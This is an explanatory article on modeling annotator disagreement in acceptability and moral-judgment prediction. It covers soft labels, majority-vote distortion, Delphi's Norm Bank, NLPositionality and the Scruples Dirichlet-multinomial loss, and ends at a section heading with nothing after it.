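# Modeling annotator disagreement instead of majority labels in acceptability prediction

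## What a majority label keeps and what it discards

Acceptability prediction is the task of predicting how acceptable people would find an action described in words. Researchers ask people, called annotators, to judge short descriptions of actions, then train or test a model on those judgments. The task has a practical use now that AI agents send email, edit calendars and buy things on behalf of a person, called the principal. A developer can use a vetting model to check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out.

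*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a set of 156 small everyday actions that an agent proposes to take for a principal. In one case, the principal writes, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find," and the agent finds a clash and proposes to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 PM. Three computer science students judged whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 actions, they split two to one on 70, and seven had no majority. The main scoring treats the 79 and the 70 alike by giving each action a majority label, the verdict that most annotators gave.

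A majority label can stay the same even when opinion shifts substantially. The benchmark includes twelve pairs of scenarios in which the proposed action is the same, but the principal either asks for it or asks for something narrower. The share of votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% when the action was requested to 52.8% when it was not, yet the majority label stayed at "act" for eight of the twelve unrequested actions. Three students are far too few to represent the public, as Pochampally acknowledges, but majority labels discard the same information with any panel, since a vote of ten to none and a vote of six to four both produce "accept".

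Averages lose the same information, even on a finer scale. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. When they asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each situation, its estimates came closer to the true averages than any single participant's ratings did. But even an accurate average doesn't show how much people disagree. Running at a football game averaged 4.55, which could come from people who all rated it near the middle or from people split between 1s and 8s.

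### What the training loss rewards

The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who gave each verdict, and to train on it directly. A label distribution in this role is a soft label; a single verdict is a hard label. The difference shows up in the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. For a hard label *y*, the standard cross-entropy loss is

−log *q_y*

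where *q_y* is the probability the model gave to that verdict. For a soft label with shares *p_k*, the loss weights every verdict by its share:

−Σ *p_k* log *q_k*

When six in ten people accept an action, its majority label is "accept". Under that hard label, a model that predicts a 0.6 probability of acceptance has a loss of 0.511 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and a model that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 0.010, so training pushes predictions toward near-certainty. Under the soft label, which keeps the 60/40 split, predicting 0.6 gives a lower loss (0.673 nats) than predicting 0.99 (about 1.85 nats). Almost all of the latter loss comes from the 40% of annotators who did not accept the action. The lowest possible loss is 0.673, which is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they split. Any loss above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the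 usual measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the real one.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets where people disagree: sentence pairs, polite and impolite requests, and hard-to-recognize photographs. Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any dataset, and on the sentence pairs they raised it from 51.8% to 55.3%. KL divergence fell on all three. The abstract reports an average drop of 32%, but the detailed results give 32% for the photographs and 13% and 16% for the other two datasets, so the average drop is smaller than the abstract reports. The correlation between the model's spread and the annotators' spread also rose on every dataset, though it reached only 0.28 on the sentence pairs.

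### How voting distorts the target

A hard-label model can't recover the 60% even from a training set with many similar actions, because each label is the outcome of a vote. If 60% of people accept an action and five random annotators vote on it, "accept" wins whenever at least three of them accept, which happens 68% of the time. With 25 annotators, it wins about 85% of the time. A model that fits majority labels well learns these percentages instead of 60%.

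| People who accept the action | 1 annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | nearly 100% |

In the last column, a majority vote of 25 annotators gives almost the same result for an action that three in ten people reject as for one that one in ten reject. Adding annotators makes the majority label more accurate about which side is larger, but less informative about how much larger it is.

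Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) showed in *How many labelers do you have?* that a simple classifier fitted to majority labels is roughly calibrated to the chance that a majority of *m* annotators gets the label right, and that its confidence, measured in log-odds, grows in proportion to the square root of *m*. The table follows this pattern. Going from 5 annotators to 25 multiplies the log-odds in the first row by 2.2, which is about the square root of five. They also compared models on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from crowd workers. The model that used every label made fewer errors and was better calibrated than the one that used majority votes.

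The first column suggests a simple fix, which is to keep one randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each action. The labels then come out "accept" 60% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that if training draws a random annotator's verdict for each item, the expected loss exactly equals the soft-label loss. In their experiments on photographs, drawing new verdicts at every pass through the data scored 0.505 against the human distribution (lower is better), compared with 0.510 for soft labels and 0.728 for majority labels. Accuracy was similar for all three, at 87.0%, 86.9% and 85.7%, so checking only accuracy would have shown little wrong with the majority labels. When the same draw was kept for 50 passes, the score worsened to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to memorize individual verdicts.

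Majority voting can filter out annotators' mistakes. If everyone would accept an action on reflection but each annotator mislabels it one time in ten, a majority vote of five returns the wrong label less than 1% of the time, while a soft label records 10% opposition that does not exist. Cheng and colleagues found that when a model's assumptions about how people label are wrong, majority labels can also locate the boundary between the two verdicts more reliably than the full set of votes. Discarding the vote shares is reasonable for someone who needs only that boundary, but a vetting model that should treat a six-to-four action differently from a ten-to-none action needs the shares as well.

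### How little a few votes reveal

Keeping the votes is less useful when there are few of them. Suppose three of five annotators accept the calendar change. With a uniform prior (before the vote, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely), the best estimate of the share of all people who accept it is 0.57, and the standard deviation is 0.175. There is still a 34% chance that most people reject it. If 60 of 100 annotators accept it, the estimate is 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.048, and the chance that most people reject it is about 2%.

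Unanimity in a small panel is no safer, because the panel can miss a substantial minority. If a fifth of the population rejects an action, all five members of a panel will still accept it about a third of the time, and all three members of a smaller panel will accept it about half the time. Some of the 79 unanimous verdicts in *DelegationBench* probably miss a minority in this way.

The number of annotators needed depends on what the model has to do. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, notes that most benchmarks in language processing collect three to five judgments per item. Kohli took 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, then trained models on random subsets of the judgments and measured how much of the benefit of using all 100 remained.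 About 10 annotators were enough to bring the predicted distribution close to the human one, but identifying which items divide people took 20 to 50. The first measure depends mostly on the size of the largest group, which a few votes estimate tolerably, while the second also depends on the smaller groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarization between groups of annotators, likewise found little gain in reliability beyond about 20 per item. Neither study was about everyday conduct, and Kohli expects the pattern to carry over, but not the exact numbers.

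Kohli also tested label smoothing, a substitute for soft labels that needs only the majority label. It moves a fixed amount of probability from that label to the other verdicts on every item. The correlation between the model's spread and the annotators' spread stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every setting, no better than with plain majority labels, compared with 0.64 for soft labels. Smoothing lowers the model's confidence on every item, so it doesn't help identify the contested ones. Strimling and colleagues had about 40 ratings per situation, which by Kohli's standard is probably enough to study the spread, but averaging the ratings discards that information.

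### Why annotators disagree

A label distribution shows that annotators disagreed but not why, and the reason matters a great deal for a vetting model. At least three things can produce a six-to-four split over the calendar change.

Some annotators may have dissented through carelessness. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, cite an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though a person who answers differently the second time may be torn rather than careless. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, checked 100 sentence pairs with 100 labels each for labels that would be wrong under almost any reading. Only four pairs had more than ten such labels, and none had more than sixteen. With quality control that careful, careless errors can explain a small amount of dissent, but not a dissent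 rate of 40%.

Or the description may be ambiguous. If it doesn't say whether Project Sync has two attendees or thirty, each annotator imagines an answer, and they disagree partly because they are judging different meetings. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text with a reclaimed slur, which nobody can classify as hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it. Instructions can also be ambiguous, for example if "acceptable" means "polite" to one annotator and "permitted" to another. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates these two problems because ambiguous instructions need to be rewritten, while an ambiguous item needs to be repaired or dropped.

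The third source is a difference in values. Two people can read the same request, know the same facts about the meeting, and still disagree, because one thinks a good assistant fixes the problems it finds and the other thinks an assistant asked for a report should only report. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that reasonable people who fully understand a labeling task may still hold different opinions, which leaves the "ground truth" undefined.

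Only a difference in values makes an action contested in the sense that matters here, that informed people divide on it. Asking again clears up a slip and supplying the missing fact clears up an ambiguity, whereas a clash of values survives both. A vetting model would ideally respond differently too: look up the attendee list when the description is ambiguous, and find out what this principal wants when values differ. Nothing in the numbers 60 and 40 separates the cases. That takes extra evidence, such as repeat judgments or a fuller description. (Division among people is also distinct from model uncertainty, the model's own ignorance of how people would judge, and whether every value deserves the same deference is a further matter.)

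### Three things a model can predict

A model can predict the majority label, the pooled distribution of all annotators' votes, or each person's judgment. The pooled distribution keeps the vote counts but discards who cast each vote, which matters once there is more than one action. Suppose ten annotators split six to four on moving the meeting, with four objecting, and split the same way on answering a colleague's email in the principal's name. The same four people may have objected both times because they dislike initiative in an assistant, or the two groups of objectors may barely overlap. The pooled distributions are identical in either case. For a minority principal, one whose judgments differ from those of most annotators on the matter at hand, the pooled distribution shows that 40% of people object but not that this principal is one of them.

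Predicting individual verdicts takes more data than predicting pooled ones, because the model has to estimate the chance of a verdict given both the action and the person, rather than the action alone. Each participant in the Strimling ratings saw only 50 of the 555 situations, so a model of that person would have to infer the other 505 verdicts from those 50 and from people who answered similarly.

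Perspectivism keeps annotators' separate judgments as data instead of merging them into one truth. It developed in response to an older tradition, which Xu and Jurgens trace to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that treated each item as having one hidden true label and used disagreement to estimate how often each annotator erred. Aroyo and Welty questioned the assumption of a single truth in 2015. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Basile, Cabitza and colleagues named the alternative "data perspectivism" and described two versions. The weak version gathers many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, while the strong version keeps them all through training and testing. They argued for perspectivism partly because it improves prediction and partly on moral grounds, since a system built on majority labels presents the larger group's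 opinion as neutral advice and leaves out people who hold a minority view. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) defines minorities by their opinions and response patterns, regardless of demographics.

Basile and colleagues acknowledged that perspectivist data needs more raters and leaves no single answer to test against, and they listed separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Testing without a single answer has proved especially difficult. Fleisig and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 review by Plank, report that most perspectivist papers still score their models against averaged labels.

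## Delphi: one verdict for every action, and whose verdict it was

Delphi is a language model that reads a short description of an action and returns a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The Allen Institute for AI released it as a public online demo in October 2021, and users almost immediately began posting its worst answers on social media. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the full account of how they built it. They wanted to predict how people in the United States would judge everyday situations, and they trained Delphi on examples of people's judgments without writing in any moral rules.

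The team built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B with extra training on common-sense questions. They chose UNICORN because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. They then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. For each action, Delphi outputs a phrase of a few words and classifies the action as good, bad or "discretionary" (up to the individual).

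Delphi responds well to context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The team also wrote 259 situations that add context to simple actions. Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as the participants' judgments, and 74.5% of the time it shifted by the right amount. A vetting model needs this ability, since moving a meeting can be fine or presumptuous depending on what the principal asked for. But Delphi gives a single verdict each time and doesn't indicate how many people would share it.

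### How the Norm Bank lost its disagreements

Jiang and colleagues assembled the Norm Bank from four existing datasets. (A fifth, Scruples, which records how an online community's votes divide, supplied only comparisons between pairs of actions.)

| Dataset | Judgments in the Norm Bank | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | A crowd worker writes a rule that judges an action |
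| Moral Stories | 144,000 | A crowd worker writes one moral and one immoral action on request |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Crowd workers mark whether a social media post is offensive |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Crowd workers label situations that are meant to be unambiguous |

ETHICS covers only clear cases, so giving each one a single label discards few disagreements. In Moral Stories, the instructions fix the verdict before anyone writes the action, so no one votes on it. A model therefore can't learn from either dataset what a contested action looks like.

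Social Chemistry matters most because it supplies almost nine-tenths of the total. *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the "Dear Abby" advice column. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers were told to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. For each rule, a worker separated the action (running a blender at 5 a.m.) from the judgment (rude) and answered questions about both.

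Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most rules had only one annotator each. The exceptions include 400 rules with 50 annotators each. So for most of the Norm Bank, there was no majority vote and no disagreement to merge.

In principle, that need not be a serious problem, because Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved that training on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict gives the same expected loss as training on the full distribution. But the Social Chemistry verdicts aren't random draws. The worker who wrote the blender rule presumably thought that running a blender at 5 a.m. was worth condemning, and someone who sees nothing wrong with it would probably not write a rule about it. The verdicts therefore come disproportionately from people with an opinion about the action, and there is no way to recover how many others would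 have been indifferent.

The format also splits moral conflicts into separate rules. Forbes and colleagues give the example of someone punching a friend who stole from them. One rule is that injuring a person is unacceptable, and another is that it's OK to want revenge. Most people could accept both, but they would disagree about whether this punch was justified, which neither rule settles.

The figure of 1.7 million also makes the data sound broader than it is. Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each rule into several training examples by rephrasing actions as questions, attaching the original situation, reversing judgments, and varying punctuation and spelling. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of annotations, so its 1.5 million entries in the Norm Bank are about four per set. The rewordings probably help the model handle different phrasing, but they add no new opinions.

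### A guess at how many people would agree

Social Chemistry does record how much disagreement workers expected. They estimated how many people would agree with each judgment, choosing from five options: under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. A model could have learned to predict this estimate along with the verdict. Delphi's training examples included the action, the situation, the judgment and its wording, but not the estimate.

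Workers' estimates of how widely others would accept a rule might not have helped much. Galarnyk and colleagues examined the 400 rules with 50 annotators each and measured agreement among the estimates with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was −0.032, so people who read the same rule agreed no more than chance would predict. Alpha can understate agreement when nearly everyone picks the same option, so the true agreement may be higher. Still, people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, and one worker's guess is a poor substitute for asking several people what they think.

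### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's predictions match crowd workers' judgments 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The test was looser than "match" suggests. Three crowd workers read each of 1,000 test examples along with Delphi's answer and said whether the answer was plausible. Delphi's answer counted as correct if at least two said yes.

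A model can score well on this test without identifying which actions are contested. Suppose that one action in ten splits people 60/40, that everyone agrees on the rest, and that raters find a verdict plausible only when they share it. A model that gets every uncontested action right would score about 96.5% if it always gave the majority verdict on the contested ones, and 95% if it chose at random. With 1,000 examples, that 1.5-point difference is about the size of the sampling error.

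A better test set would not solve the problem, because accuracy depends only on which verdict a model ranks first, not on whether the model gave that verdict a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

Most of the test seems to consist of easy cases. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy under automatic scoring after training on just 0.1% of the examples (fewer than 2,000), and 93.2% after training on the full dataset. If so little data is enough to get most verdicts right, a high score mainly reflects judgments that almost everyone shares.

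The "discretionary" class includes both actions that people agree are nobody else's business, like mowing the lawn, and actions that people disagree about. A vetting model can let the first kind go ahead, while the second may require checking with the principal. To calculate two-way accuracy, the team combined "discretionary" with "good", since the boundary between them is often unclear. If a developer did the same in a vetting model, it would approve any contested action labeled "discretionary".

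To test Delphi-Hybrid, a variant that adds explicit moral principles such as "do not kill" and looks for contradictions between them and Delphi's own predictions, Jiang and colleagues collected difficult questions from users of the public demo. They asked five annotators to judge each question and separated the questions on which all five agreed from the rest. They scored both groups by accuracy against the majority label. The same data could also have shown whether Delphi was less confident on the questions that divided the annotators, a result that a vetting model would depend on.

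### Whose verdicts they were

Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", though many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues report this as a failure of cultural awareness. Delphi's answers do vary with culture in some cases. For example, it rates greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. The training judgments came mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States, and the team acknowledges that the model mostly reflects those workers' expectations.

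Keeping every annotator's vote would not have fixed the left-hand error, because a label distribution records disagreement only among the people who took part. If none of them knows the Indian norm, the distribution will show near-unanimous approval, which looks even more reassuring than a single label.

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires about morality, reworded to suit its input format. Delphi put personal autonomy ahead of community and religious duty, and it gave care and fairness more weight than loyalty, authority and purity. Earlier studies had found the first pattern among Americans, especially younger ones, and the second among American liberals. Both patterns fit US crowd workers, who tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. The evidence is somewhat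 fragile because Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire in early trials, so the researchers had to infer its priorities from how consistently it rejected mildly opposing versions.

### NLPositionality: comparing the labels with people around the world

A more direct test is to ask a wider range of people to judge the same actions. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, collected 11,294 new judgments on 300 actions from Social Chemistry. The judgments came from 612 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. Each volunteer saw up to 25 actions and rated them on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

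For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each action and compared these averages with the original dataset labels, with Delphi's predictions and with GPT-4's. Their measure was Pearson's correlation:

*r* = Σ(*x_i* − *x̄*)(*y_i* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x_i* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y_i* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x_i* is a group's average rating of action *i*, and *y_i* is the label or prediction for that action. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are some of the results, with countries grouped into the cultural regions of the World Values Survey:

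| Group | Ratings | Dataset labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Women | 4,368 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
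| Men | 4,082 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Non-binary people | 858 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| People aged 30 to 40 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The broad pattern is plausible and matches what is known about the annotators. But the size of each group strongly affects the alignment scores, so the gaps between groups are less certain than they look.

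The 281 ratings from Latin America are spread over 300 actions, so a typical "group average" is one person's opinion, whereas the average for English-speaking countries combines about 28. Individual ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when two groups hold identical views. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings as *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the reliability of a single rating. If we use Krippendorff's alpha among participants from English-speaking countries, 0.51, as a rough value for *ρ*, the reliability is 0.97 for 28 ratings and 0.51 for one. Even if Latin American participants had exactly the same views as those from English-speaking countries, we would still expect their correlation with the dataset to fall from 0.76 to about 0.55.

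Noise alone could therefore account for about two-thirds of the gap. This calculation is crude, and the Baltic countries don't fit it well, since they reached 0.73 with even fewer ratings. Correlations based on so few ratings are unstable. When the researchers grouped people by where they lived at the time instead of where they had lived longest, Latin America's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The original 0.45 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is not enough to determine whether Latin Americans hold very different views from the annotators.

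The result for non-binary people is based on more data but needs similar caution. Their correlation with the dataset labels is 0.60, compared with 0.74 for women, who gave five times as many ratings. People aged 30 to 40 gave almost the same number of ratings as non-binary people and scored 0.66, a gap of 0.06 rather than 0.14. Non-binary people still have the lowest figure of the three genders in every column, so there may well be a real difference, though a smaller one than it first appears from the table.

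Santy and colleagues selected actions that a Social Chemistry worker had marked as controversial, guessing that about 50% of people would agree. Different groups would probably agree more about a random sample of everyday conduct, but whose opinion a vetting model predicts matters most for controversial actions. The alpha of 0.51 among English-speaking participants shows moderate agreement about actions that were supposed to split people evenly, which is another reason to distrust the workers' guesses.

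GPT-4 matched the English-speaking averages more closely than Delphi did (0.74 against 0.61), even though these actions come from the main dataset behind Delphi's training. Yet Delphi comfortably beats GPT-4 on the Norm Bank test. One likely explanation is that the Norm Bank score depends partly on familiarity with the dataset's conventions, which makes it a weaker measure of how well a model predicts people's judgments in general.

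Correlation also misses consistent differences in ratings, which matter to anyone building a vetting model. If a group rated every action one point lower than its rating in the dataset, the correlation would still be 1, but many actions would change from acceptable to unacceptable. Averaging hides disagreement within each group, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a person's attitudes may be a better guide than demographics.

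In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues ran a related comparison on eleven newer language models. They asked each model how many people would agree with each of the 400 heavily annotated rules, then counted the steps on the five-option scale between its answer and the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29, and all eleven came closest to people who had never married and had no children. They also report a tilt toward higher incomes, but three models, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income bracket.

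These results are less stable than they appear. Only 100 annotators took part, so some groups must have been small, and changing the prompt format raised one model's average distance on the same set of rules from 0.47 steps to 1.36. The models are also several generations old. The researchers compared each model with a group's most common answer, which discarded the disagreement within the group, much as a majority label does.

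### From describing judgments to blocking actions

Researchers have used Delphi to steer other AI systems as well as to study opinion. Some members of the team, with other researchers, used it to guide agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. Jiang and colleagues also used it with a story-writing model. They had the model generate several possible sentences and kept the one Delphi rated most morally positive. Human raters gave the resulting stories prosocial scores 12.1% to 30.5% higher than stories from the strongest alternative methods, with no loss of language quality.

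Here, the system uses the verdict when it chooses what to say. If people are divided over a sentence, the system may choose a blander one, which does little harm because another sentence is always available. Rejecting an agent's proposed action can do more harm. If a vetting model rejects the calendar change, the principal still has the scheduling conflict and may never find out that the agent had a solution.

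*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix et al., 2022) argues that models of this kind are "unsafe at any accuracy", and part of its criticism concerns the data. Delphi's outputs include that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, and that Mormons shouldn't either. The first two are health advice and the third is a religious rule, but Delphi gives the same kind of verdict for all three. This is also a problem for vetting, because a dangerous action may need to be stopped regardless of what the principal wants, while a merely impolite one probably doesn't.

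Their deeper objection is to treating averaged judgments as ethics. Even a perfect model of the Norm Bank could only reproduce what a poll of its annotators would have found at the time. (Workers annotated Social Chemistry between November 2019 and May 2020.) Moral norms change because people argue about them and dissent from the accepted view, and an average of existing opinions can't replace that argument. Also, no one can hold a model responsible for its verdict.

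Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi describes people's judgments and does not prescribe what is right. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and they say Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should act. Talat and colleagues had already rejected this defense when the team made it in 2021. They argued that a moral judgment ranks some states of the world above others, so a model that generates such judgments is prescribing, whatever its developers intended.

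That seems too strong as a general claim. A pollster who reports that 80% of Americans consider something wrong has not said that it is wrong. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without mentioning who thinks so or how many. An output such as "about 80% of US crowd workers would object" would fit the team's defense much better, but producing it would require label distributions, which the Norm Bank mostly lacks.

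Even a perfectly accurate description of people's judgments doesn't by itself justify blocking an action. Suppose a vetting model correctly predicts that 60% of annotators would object to moving the meeting, and the software stops the agent. The principal can reasonably ask why those people's opinion should decide what happens to the principal's own calendar, and the accuracy of the prediction doesn't answer that question. The developer who set the rule decided that majority disapproval was a good enough reason to intervene, and that decision is a prescription. The defense that Delphi only describes people's judgments may therefore still work for Delphi as a research project, but it doesn't work for a product that acts on Delphi's output.

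Jiang and colleagues' own test for bias also measures Delphi against a standard of what is right, since a model that faithfully described a prejudiced population would fail it. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social and demographic identities to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for identities defined by social class or wealth. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. The team argues that future systems should combine learned judgments with principles of justice imposed from above. This is sensible, but it accepts that a description of people's judgments shouldn't decide matters by itself.

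They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that some moral views are shared very widely across cultures. Blocking an action because most people disapprove of it is easiest to defend in those cases, since few principals will disagree and the action is often seriously harmful. The defense gets weaker as opinion divides. A developer might reasonably block an action that 98% of people reject and have the agent ask the principal about one that 55% reject, but Delphi can return "it's wrong" for both.

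## Scruples: predicting how a community's votes divide

Delphi's developers took only pairwise comparisons of actions from Scruples. The main part of that dataset includes a count of how many people gave each verdict, which the Norm Bank mostly lacks. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, who describe the dataset in *SCRUPLES* (2021), built it from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually an abbreviation such as NTA ("not the asshole"). The dataset, first released in 2020, contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts.

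One author asks, "AITA for keeping quiet about my friend cheating on his wife?" The author thinks it is none of their business but has started to feel bad for the wife, who looks happy. Fifteen people voted:

| Who is in the wrong? | Votes on this anecdote | Share of all votes in the development set |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 7 | 29.8% |
| The other person | 8 | 54.4% |
| Everybody | 0 | 4.8% |
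| Nobody | 0 | 8.9% |
| Need more information | 0 | 2.1% |

The majority label is "other", so in a dataset of majority labels, a single vote would decide that the author was not at fault. The classes indicate who is to blame, but they convert fairly easily into judgments of the author's action. "Author" and "everybody" mean that the action was wrong, while "other" and "nobody" mean that it wasn't.

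Half of the anecdotes have eight votes or fewer. The average is about 19, because a few popular stories have thousands. Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post. They used each story's original text because people sometimes edit their posts in response to comments, and a model could learn the outcome from the edits.

The second part of Scruples contains 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes' titles. For each pair, five crowd workers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues first screened the workers with software that estimates reliability from how well each worker agrees with the others. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove some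 careful people with unusual values, whose disagreement the dataset is meant to record.

### Two meanings of 0.5

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw outputs *z_j* into probabilities that sum to 1:

*q_j* = e^(*z_j*) / Σ e^(*z_k*)

When a model's softmax probability that people will accept an action is 0.5, people may be evenly divided, or they may all agree but the model can't predict whether they accept or reject the action. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish division among people from model uncertainty.

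Even with soft-label training, a prediction of 0.5 can reflect either disagreement among people or the model's own uncertainty. If a network can't distinguish anecdotes that everyone accepts from equally common ones that everyone rejects, it minimizes its soft-label loss by predicting 0.5 for both. That is also the best prediction for an anecdote that splits people in half.

A vetting model needs to distinguish its own uncertainty about how people would judge from a real division among them, because better training could reduce only the uncertainty.

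### Deriving the Dirichlet-multinomial layer

Lourie and colleagues replace the softmax with a layer that outputs a range of possible vote shares instead of a single estimate. The derivation starts with the votes. Suppose that *N* people vote on an anecdote and that *p_j* is the share of the community who would choose class *j*. If they vote independently, the probability of getting *Y_j* votes for each class follows the multinomial distribution:

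P(*Y* | *p*) = [*N*! / ∏ *Y_j*!] × ∏ *p_j*^(*Y_j*)

The model doesn't have the true shares *p*, so it needs a probability distribution over them. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter *α_j* for each class. Writing *A* for the sum of the parameters, its density is:

f(*p* | *α*) = [Γ(*A*) / ∏ Γ(*α_j*)] × ∏ *p_j*^(*α_j* − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(*n* + 1) = *n*! when *n* is a whole number.

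To get the probability of the votes without knowing *p*, we multiply the two expressions and integrate over every possible set of shares. The powers of *p_j* add up to *Y_j* + *α_j* − 1, so the product has the shape of another Dirichlet distribution with parameters *α_j* + *Y_j*. Since any probability density integrates to 1, we can read off the integral from its normalizing constant. It is ∏ Γ(*Y_j* + *α_j*) / Γ(*N* + *A*). Putting the pieces together gives the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution:

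P(*Y* | *α*) = [Γ(*N* + 1) Γ(*A*) / Γ(*N* + *A*)] × ∏ [Γ(*Y_j* + *α_j*) / (Γ(*Y_j* + 1) Γ(*α_j*))]

The training loss is −log P(*Y* | *α*). (The formula printed in the paper has Γ(*N*) and Γ(*Y_j*) without the +1. Taken literally, this breaks down whenever a class gets no votes, because Γ(0) is infinite. The missing terms don't depend on the network's output, so the slip wouldn't change what the network learns.)

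The network needs little modification. It produces the same raw outputs *z_j* as before, and the new layer sets *α_j* = e^(*z_j*), which keeps every parameter positive. The average predicted share for class *j* is *α_j* / *A*, which is exactly the softmax probability. What the layer adds is *A*, called the concentration. For a class with average share *m*, the standard deviation of the predicted share is

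√[*m*(1 − *m*) / (*A* + 1)]

so a larger concentration means a narrower range.

With two classes, "accept" and "reject", parameters of (1, 1) and (40, 40) both give an average share of 0.5. With (1, 1), the standard deviation is 0.29 and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the output gives almost no information about how people would vote. With (40, 40), the standard deviation is 0.056 and the share who accept is probably between 39% and 61%, which is a confident prediction of a roughly even split.

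The loss treats these outputs differently once the votes are in. Suppose 15 people vote:

| Votes | Loss with (1, 1) | Loss with (40, 40) | Soft-label loss with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 2.77 | 1.71 | 0.69 |
| 15 to 0 | 2.77 | 9.28 | 0.69 |

Predicting (40, 40) scores well if the vote is close and very badly if it is unanimous. Predicting (1, 1) scores worse on a close vote but much better on a unanimous one. The soft-label loss depends only on the average share, which is the same for both predictions, so it can't favor the better one.

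### Where the concentration comes from

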